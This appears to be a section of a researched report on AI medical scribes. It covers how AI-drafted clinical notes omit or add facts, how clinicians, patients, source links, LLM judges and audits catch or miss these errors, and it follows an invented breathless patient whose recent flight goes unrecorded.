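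Clinicians add some hedges for legal protection rather than to express doubt. One specialist writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" in case the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. A reader can't tell from that phrase whether the specialist was unsure. If clinicians hedge everything to protect themselves, readers may stop paying attention to the hedges that express real doubt.

If the invented patient's doctor made the same kind of edit, changing "heart failure exacerbation" to "likely heart failure exacerbation", the emergency doctor would at least know that the diagnosis was uncertain. But she would not know that a clot was one of the alternatives, because the first doctor would still see no reason to mention the flight.

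### Reading a draft is different from writing a note

A doctor who writes a note from scratch has to recall what happened during the visit. Checking whether each statement in a draft is true is easier, because the statement reminds the doctor of the relevant part of the visit. For example, a sentence about swollen ankles reminds the doctor of looking at the patient's ankles.

Nothing in the draft reminds the doctor of the flight, so to notice that it is missing, he has to remember the conversation on his own while reading an account that looks complete. He may also have seen fifteen other patients since. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* describes cases in which clinicians didn't recognise their own notes or didn't remember the patient at the next visit. If AI scribes weaken clinicians' memory of a visit, they also make clinicians less likely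 to catch the scribes' omissions when reviewing the note.

Writing a note can also help a doctor work out what is wrong. One of the Dutch GPs said that summarising was part of their clinical reasoning and that the tool could take this away. For example, a doctor typing "breathless, calf pain, recent long flight" on one line might think of a clot for the first time. Other GPs in the study found that the tool helped them think in a more structured way, so the effect probably varies between doctors.

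The Dutch notes give some reason for concern. Van Linschoten and colleagues observed 535 consultations, about half of them on days when the GPs used the scribe. On those days, the section for the patient's account was 15% longer and the plan was 57% longer, yet the notes recorded 20% fewer symptoms. The GPs said they reviewed and adjusted nearly every summary, but their edits evidently didn't restore the usual number of symptoms.

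Some of the missing symptoms may have been trivial. The study also compared different patients on different days, although the result held when the researchers allowed for the type of complaint. The pattern is still worrying, because a symptom that doesn't fit the diagnosis is often the only sign in a note that the diagnosis may be wrong.

Reading the transcript would solve part of the memory problem, but it takes too long to do routinely. At 150 words a minute, a fifteen-minute consultation produces about 2,250 words, which would take more than nine minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The Dutch GPs saved an average of 43 seconds per consultation on documentation, so a full check would take many times longer than the time the scribe saved.

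Reviewers can notice some omissions. The physicians who rated drafts for Taylor and colleagues and chart summaries for Kahl and colleagues reported omissions more often than unsupported or false statements, though a doctor who only wants to finish the day's notes may be less alert.

Combining the two tasks might help. For instance, a doctor could write the assessment and leave the history to the scribe. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which notes that clinicians wrote with AI had the highest approval rates. Higher approval doesn't show that the notes were more accurate, but a doctor who writes part of the note has to recall at least some of the visit without prompting.

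### Edited summaries in New York

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* tested what happens when doctors have little time to improve a draft. The researchers chose 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health in December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each stay had two accounts, one by a physician and one by an LLM. Ten residents spent ten minutes on each patient's record and then had three minutes to edit each account, without knowing which one the LLM had written. Attending physicians, who are fully qualified specialists, then compared the edited versions.

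The residents changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Their edits altered the meaning of the LLM's accounts about half as much as that of the physicians' accounts (2.4% against 4.9%, on an automated measure). The attending physicians rated the edited LLM accounts three points higher for completeness on a ten-point scale, and about equal for concision and coherence. But they judged them to contain more unsupported additions, by about one point.

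The LLM's drafts probably needed less work in some respects, since they ended up more complete. But some unsupported additions remained after editing, even though removing them was part of the residents' task. In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), lead researcher William Small warns that AI "can convince clinicians" that its output is correct.

The residents didn't know which texts came from a machine, though some may have guessed, so automation bias in the strict sense can't easily explain the result. It seems more likely that a fluent, well-organised account gives any reader fewer reasons to stop and check. If so, labelling a draft as AI-written may not be enough to make people read it more carefully.

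Three minutes is short, and a doctor who had treated the patient for a week would probably catch more. But the residents were in a similar position to a hospital doctor who meets a patient shortly before discharge and has to sign the summary. NYU Langone has since added source links to its summaries.

Some clinicians check less over time even without such pressure. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, warns that doctors may be tempted to spend less time on review as they get used to the tools. Better scribes could make this worse, because a doctor who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty drafts has less reason to expect an error in the next one. Good Morning America quotes Daniel Yang, an executive at Kaiser Permanente, a US health system that provides scribes to more than 25,000 clinicians, as saying that hallucinations were "quite rare" but also that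 physicians review the notes because the technology isn't perfect.

### Errors that patients found

Some errors get past the clinician and reach the patient. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began looking into AI scribes after patients told its local branches about mistakes in their records. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (Healthwatch England, July 2026) combines a nationally representative poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories from people who chose to send them in.

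One patient's summary contained the wrong diagnosis. The patient, a healthcare professional, noticed the error and had it corrected, but was told it was a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes that didn't match what they remembered or had meant to say. One person, however, found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases from the watchdog's warning. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told they had the condition. Another note recorded advice to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In a third case, the summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine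 medicine.

Stanciuc argues that patients are the least equipped to know what a note should have said. This is true of some medical details, such as the meaning of a scan, but patients were at the appointment and often have only one to remember that day. They know whether they take Prozac, and the hypothetical patient knows that she mentioned her flight. She may not know that the flight matters, though, so she could read the note, agree with every sentence and not think to complain.

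Patients can help check a note only if they see it and know that it began as an AI draft. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the previous year, nearly 90% were not aware of any AI scribe, though many of those appointments may not have involved one. NHS England requires clinicians to tell patients about a scribe at the start of a session, but some people who wrote to Healthwatch said that nobody had told them. Some Dutch GPs used the summary to check with patients that the scribe had recorded the information correctly.

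The 44 stories can't show how common these errors are, because people with a bad experience are more likely to send one in. Healthwatch says it is still unclear whether AI scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the content. NHS clinicians already have a duty to do this, so either many patients don't know about it or they want better evidence that the checks happen.

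### A warning that points to the doubtful case

Telling doctors to be careful may do little on its own. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores despite their training on AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested whether a prompt at the moment of decision could help.

Seventy-two physicians with AI training each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. Half of the physicians, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to give them realistic expectations. For each case, they then saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families.

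Physicians who saw the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be anything from slight to large. The physicians received both prompts together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it showed them which recommendations to doubt, whereas a general accuracy figure is the same for good and bad recommendations.

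This suggests that a warning to doctors reviewing notes should point to a particular draft or sentence. Doctors would probably soon stop reading a standard reminder to check for errors that looks the same on every draft. A targeted warning has its own risk, since a green light could encourage a doctor to skim a draft that all three models had wrongly accepted. A green light beside the invented patient's note would make the missing flight even harder to notice.

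The trial tested diagnostic advice on written cases that gave both the physicians and the models the facts. To flag the omission in the invented note, the models would have to read the transcript and link a flight and a painful calf to a possible clot. Under the MHRA's guidance, a scribe would be a medical device in Great Britain if it also suggested that diagnosis. Its maker could avoid this classification by leaving the feature out, but the doctor would then have to notice the omission without help.

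A less demanding option would be to ask the doctor, before the draft appears, for one line naming the main problem and anything the patient said that didn't fit it. The doctor would then recall the visit before the draft could shape that memory, much as listing alternatives early may reduce anchoring. This would take perhaps 15 of the 43 seconds that the Dutch GPs saved. It might still fail in the invented case, because the doctor may not have noticed that the flight didn't fit.

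## Source links, automated checks and audits

Hospitals and software makers can add other checks before or after a clinician signs a note. Software can link each statement to its source, a second AI model can compare the note with the transcript, staff can audit a sample of notes, and patients can read their own. The invented patient's note is a hard test for all of these checks because every sentence matches the conversation, but the note leaves out her long flight and painful calf.

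### What a source link can confirm

A source link connects a statement in a note to the transcript passage or earlier record that supports it. Parambath and colleagues describe how their software makes these links for chart summaries. It turns each sentence of the summary and the original note into a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning, then finds the note sentence whose numbers are most similar to those of the summary sentence. If the similarity score is at least 0.70, where 1 is the closest possible match, the software classes the statement as verified. A clinician who clicks on the statement sees the original note with the matching sentence highlighted.

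The score measures how similar two sentences are, not whether one supports the other. "The scan showed a clot" and "the scan showed no clot" could easily score above 0.70. A clinician who clicks the link and reads the highlighted sentence would notice the contradiction, but clinicians in the study chose for themselves which statements to check. They gave the software a high usability score (86 out of 100), but usability scores are weak evidence of how well a tool works. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, 87.5% of physicians said that AI summaries would make them faster, although the summaries had saved them no significant time.

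Better evidence comes from Duke Health in North Carolina. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, a tool that searches a patient's record and links every claim in its answer to a source. Twenty staff each worked through ten cases, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system. They averaged 6.0 minutes per case with Scout and 9.7 without it. Physicians who didn't know which answers came from Scout rated its answers 0.84 points higher for completeness on a scale from 0 to 10, and about the same for accuracy.

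Scout therefore seems to have helped people leave out less. Its search may have helped more than its links, but the trial could not separate the two effects because it had no version of Scout without links. Each task also came with a template, and an empty field, unlike a blank page, reminds people to look for specific information.

Source links can also make an outdated statement look reliable. Gao and colleagues checked Scout's answers for five patients by hand and found that some of the errors came from old information that newer notes contradicted. A reader who followed the link would find an old note that supported the statement.

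In the invented case, a link from "heart failure exacerbation" would lead to the passage where the doctor gives that diagnosis. The note doesn't mention the flight, so no link leads to it. A reader might still happen to notice it if the patient mentioned it just before the highlighted passage. The citations in Stanford's MedAgentBrief summaries have the same limitation.

### How well LLM judges notice omissions

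An LLM judge for clinical notes reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether these judges detect what a note leaves out. They published it alongside Fox and colleagues' census of three AI scribes.

To score the judges, the researchers needed notes with exactly one known error. They had a model list the facts in each transcript, and other models checked the list. They then corrected a clinician's note until it agreed with the list, and made a flawed copy by changing one thing. This produced 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs the flawed copy lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one.

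The checking models rejected 55 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact remained somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally.

The researchers compared eight judge designs, all built on the same GPT model. The designs covered every combination of three choices:

- The judge checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also checked that nothing important was missing.
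- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- It answered once, or eight times with the answers averaged.

Their main measure, paired discrimination, shows how often a judge scores the flawed note below its correct twin, with ties counting as half:

D = (pairs where the flawed note scores lower + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5. The best design scored the note with an omission lower in 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%, so its result was 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63.

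The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The simplest design, which gave a single yes-or-no answer on whether the transcript supported the note, scored 0.50 on omissions. This is unsurprising, because removing a fact from a note doesn't make the remaining sentences less true.

A hospital has only one version of each note, so it also needs to know how often a judge flags flawed notes and how often it wrongly flags complete ones. The best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The two yes-or-no designs that also looked for missing information flagged 40% to 42% of the flawed notes, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

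Changing the instructions helped only a little. In its own product, the researchers' company, Composo, uses a judge whose prompt states that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not improve detection. Adding an explicit instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes, which is too many for routine use. A program that rewrites prompts produced no improvement on notes it had not used.

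Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission gives the automated judge nothing to look up. The judge can search the transcript for a false allergy listed in a note, but a missing allergy leaves no text to check. People may not share this weakness. The researchers cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, whether or not the errors were omissions.

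One of the designs did better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagging about 20% of notes with an omission and 2% of complete notes. It still scored far higher on added or altered content (0.96) than on omissions (0.68). The GPT judges answered without reasoning first. Letting one of them reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, so later models may well do better than these results suggest.

Judges can also be wrong about text that is present. At Duke, GPT-4.1 checked 187 claims Scout had made about five patients and marked 17 as unsupported. Human reviewers found that the record supported 11 of those 17. They also confirmed all 170 claims the judge had accepted, so a judge like this could greatly reduce the number of claims people need to check. But because it started from the claims in Scout's answers, it is a poor way to look for facts Scout left out.

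### Listing the facts before checking the note

Judges did much better when they had a list of specific facts to look for. In the multi-step version of this method, a model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, then grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. A judge looks for each fact in the note, and a further check reviews any that seem missing. If a critical fact is missing, the software flags the note and names the fact.

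For the invented patient's first appointment, the list might look like this:

| Fact from the transcript | Possible grade | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| She has known heart failure | Critical | Yes |
| She has become breathless | Critical | Yes |
| The doctor thinks her heart failure has worsened | Critical | Yes |
| She recently took a long flight | Critical | No |
| She has pain in one calf | Critical | No |

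The judge now answers five narrow questions instead of the open question "Is anything missing?", and the doctor gets a warning that the note doesn't mention the flight or the calf pain.

The single-prompt version came from the program that rewrites prompts. One of the program's prompts told the judge to list the facts and then check each one, but the judge had too little room to do this. The same prompt worked much better when the researchers gave the judge more room to reason. The judge scores each note out of 10, and the researchers flagged a note if it scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

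| Result on the constructed notes | Multi-step version | Single-prompt version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged notes with an omission | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Flagged notes with a critical omission | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Flagged complete notes by mistake | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician sees | The missing fact and its grade | A score below 10 |

Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes and 200 of them lack something important. The multi-step version would flag about 49 of those 200, along with 22 complete notes. Of the 929 notes without a flag, 151 (16%) would still have an omission, compared with 20% of all notes before the check, so the absence of a flag is only slightly reassuring. With the single prompt, about 14% of the notes without a flag would have an omission.

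How many omissions the software catches also depends on how it combines its answers. On average, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the total. In a smaller test set, flagging notes with a low percentage caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that tracks only an average completeness score could therefore miss most of the important omissions that its software has found.

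The rates also changed a great deal when the researchers tried both versions on 261 notes from their census, all written by commercial scribes. The multi-step version flagged 51.7% of notes with a known omission, but also 22.4% of notes in which the census had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the census missed. Moving the single prompt's threshold brought its rates down to 32.2% and 5.2%, so a hospital would need to set the threshold using its own notes.

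The method's advantage calls for caution. The researchers also used fact lists to build the test notes, which could have favoured judges that work the same way, although a simpler fact-list judge with different prompts did about equally well. A physician sided with the multi-step version in all ten disagreements the researchers selected, but that physician was one of the authors. No independent clinician has confirmed that the omissions in the test would count as poor documentation. The multi-step version was also weak at finding added or altered content, so a hospital would need another judge for that.

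### A missing fact that survives elsewhere

Both versions failed when a note left a fact out of its main place but still mentioned it elsewhere. The multi-step version flagged none of the 57 such notes. The single prompt flagged four (7%), about as often as it flagged complete notes.

Suppose the invented patient's note leaves calf pain out of her history, but the last line of the plan reads "paracetamol for calf pain". A judge that checks the note for calf pain will find it and not flag an omission. In one sense this is right, since the fact is in the note. In 37 of the 61 such pairs the researchers built, the fact still appeared in the assessment or plan, the part of a note that people use most.

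But calf pain next to paracetamol looks like a minor separate complaint, whereas calf pain next to breathlessness might make a doctor think of a clot. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, which could show that the calf pain is missing from the history, but not that it might be related to the breathlessness.

### Why a clinician's note is a poor answer key

Researchers often score an AI-drafted note by comparing it with a clinician's note about the same consultation. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of these reference notes, from one British and one American collection, against their transcripts. Every note had at least one discrepancy that could affect how a reader understood or treated the patient. The average was 10.7 per British note and 7.1 per American note.

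Missing facts were the most common problem, but the clinicians' notes also showed hardening. In one consultation the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a bruise as a definite diagnosis.

This result makes the 98 notes unreliable as an answer key. They weren't necessarily all bad notes, since an AI model checked them under strict instructions and the British ones were deliberately brief. If the invented patient's doctor had written the reference note, he would probably have left out the flight. An AI draft that also left it out would match his note, while one that included it could lose marks for irrelevant detail. A scribe would therefore score best by repeating the doctor's framing.

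The transcript is a better standard for what people said, but it doesn't determine what belongs in the note. The researchers had a model list the facts in consultations they had written themselves. It found an average of 42.4 per consultation, while their own lists averaged 24.1. A note that included every fact the model found would be complete but tiring to read.

This kind of check works only if the transcript still exists. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* argues that hospitals should audit transcripts as well as notes, because transcripts show more directly which diagnoses a clinician considered and what the patient wanted. It adds that scribe companies have no common standard for handling recordings and transcripts.

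*Response to Sun and Colleagues* argues that hospitals need not keep transcripts if a clinician has edited the AI's text, since hospitals don't routinely record the conversations behind summaries that clinicians write themselves. The argument is consistent, but it leaves out the AI scribe's initial choice of what to include, which nobody can check later without the transcript.

### Auditing a sample of notes

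The pilot at the University of California, Davis, shows how a health system can audit drafts without taking much of physicians' time. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate ten of their own drafts on each of two days. The survey took a median of 38 seconds per note. Most physicians rated fewer notes than requested, and the ratings covered 356 of 7,545 drafts, or 4.7%.

A sample of 356 notes is large enough to estimate how often common errors occur, but it can miss rare ones. The margin of error on the pilot's 18% omission rate is about four percentage points either way, and would be somewhat wider in practice because notes by the same physician tend to be alike. If a dangerous error occurred in one note in 1,000, there would be about a 70% chance (0.999³⁵⁶) that the sample contained none.

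The pilot also combined the ratings into a quality score. Each note could earn one point for each of four error types, and lost 0.2 points for every step of severity from 0 to 5:

Quality = Σ (1 − 0.2 × severity)

A note whose only error is an omission of the highest severity scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 out of 4. A note with two moderate errors of severity 3 scores 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.8, so it ranks below the first note, even though the first is more dangerous. A health system that uses a score like this should review severe errors separately.

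The team also recommends tracking how many drafts physicians edit heavily or sign unchanged. Physicians had changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes with usable data. A rise in that figure could mean that physicians were checking less carefully or that the drafts had improved.

Physicians who audit their own notes can miss the same things they missed at sign-off. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes another medical group that relied on clinicians to audit their own notes at random. An outside auditor with the transcript would have a better chance of finding the flight, but would need much longer than 38 seconds.

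Duke's routine depends less on the person who used the tool. Clinical experts review Scout's output for each new use and add the cases to a reference set. When the model or prompt changes, staff can rerun those cases and use an LLM judge to check for new errors. This is a good way to catch updates that make the tool worse, but it can't reveal a fact that the experts overlooked.

### A proposal for checks before billing

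In US hospitals, specialist staff often review a patient's record before the hospital sends a bill to the insurer. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, propose using this step to check records that AI has helped to write. They describe three ways in which such records can fail:

- **Unsupported addition:** the record contains facts or certainty that the evidence doesn't justify.
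- **Clinically meaningful loss:** the record loses details such as timing, doubt or alternative diagnoses.
- **Propagation:** later notes, summaries and billing codes repeat a weak statement.

Their main example is a woman who becomes breathless after a long flight and has a confirmed clot in her lung. The emergency note is shortened to "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation". The diagnosis is correct, but the next clinician doesn't learn what provoked the clot or how much oxygen she needed.

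Smith and Judeh want doctors to set the rules for these AI tools, and reviewers to see the source of each important statement. Hospitals would track changes to models and prompts, audit samples of records, and keep a trail of what the AI wrote and what people changed. They also propose a simple measure for the audits:

Unsupported-statement rate = unsupported / (supported + unsupported)

If reviewers found 180 supported statements, 10 unsupported ones and 10 they couldn't judge, the unsupported rate would be 10/190, or 5.3%, and they would report the last group separately. This formula counts only statements in the record, so a hospital would have to measure omissions separately, as the authors also suggest.

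Nobody has tested this proposal, as its authors acknowledge. They list a company, Accuity Delivery Systems, among their affiliations. The review happens after the hospital has assigned billing codes, which limits what it could do for patients, because the family doctor may already have acted on the discharge summary.

A billing reviewer would also have little reason to question the invented patient's hospital stay, because her BNP and her weight loss on diuretics support the diagnosis on the bill. The nurse's entry about the flight would matter only to someone asking whether the diagnosis was right.

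### Labels and patients' corrections

Labeling AI-written text could help readers know when to be more careful. The available evidence concerns patients' reactions to messages from their doctors. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that disclosing the use of AI did not greatly reduce patients' satisfaction. Patients preferred the shortest disclosure, which described the message as written by the doctor with the support of automated tools.

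This weakens one objection to labels, but it doesn't show whether a label helps anyone find an error. A label on a whole note may not help much if most notes carry one, and it doesn't indicate what the AI left out. Marking which sentences the clinician wrote or changed might be more useful, since a reader could then see whether the diagnosis came from the clinician or from the draft.

*Response to Sun and Colleagues* argues that patients don't need a notice when a clinician has edited the text, because harm and bias then don't arise. The evidence on editing doesn't support that assumption. At NYU Langone, for example, AI summaries still contained more unsupported additions than physicians' summaries after residents had edited both.

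Patients who find an error may struggle to get it corrected. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, cite earlier research in which patients often found serious errors in their notes, and other work on what discourages them from speaking up. They also analysed 484 comments from online forums for clinicians. One commenter, writing as a patient with an accent, had been in hospital with severe shingles, but the AI had written at length about HIV. The commenter said that nobody had corrected such mistakes.

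Nobody can verify an anonymous comment, and the study gives no rate of errors or corrections. Atiku and Olakotan argue that health systems need an enforceable process for disputing a note, because letting patients read it achieves little if nobody has to respond to their objections. A correction should also reach everyone who received the original. If the invented patient's doctor added the flight to his own note a week later, the emergency department might still have a summary that omits it.

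A clinic might also learn more by asking patients "Did you tell us anything that isn't here?" than by asking "Is this note correct?" The invented patient would find nothing wrong if she checked each sentence, but the first question might lead her to mention the flight even if she had no idea why it mattered. This would be easy to try, although some patients would probably list many things that a good note should leave out.

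### When every sentence is supported

The fact list is the automated check most likely to find the flight and the calf pain, but only if the model grades at least one of them as critical. Fox and colleagues gave their models written rules under which a fact is critical if leaving it out could plausibly change what the next clinician does. One of their examples of a merely supporting fact is a secondary symptom that "neither supports nor threatens the diagnosis".

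The doctor's opinion in the transcript could sway a model's grading, just as it could sway a human reviewer. If the model graded the calf pain as only a supporting fact, the software would detect that it was missing but not flag the note. Also flagging missing supporting facts would catch far more omissions (59.0%), but it would flag 35.7% of complete notes too.

One possible solution, as with human reviewers, is to hide the doctor's diagnosis from the model before it grades the facts. Another is to ask the model whether each fact would matter if the diagnosis were wrong. Nobody in these studies tested either idea. Both would probably produce more false alarms, since almost any symptom fits some other serious illness.

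An audit of patients' later outcomes could reveal that kind of error. Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should measure the safety of AI scribes after clinicians sign the notes, because other people and software then copy, summarise and reuse them. For example, a hospital could take every breathless patient whose AI-drafted note named heart failure and count how many were diagnosed with a clot within 30 days, as Ly and colleagues did with triage entries. The audit would need thousands of patients and a comparison group, and the results would come too late to help anyone in the sample. But the count would not depend on whether the first doctor, the scribe or the judge thought the flight was important.
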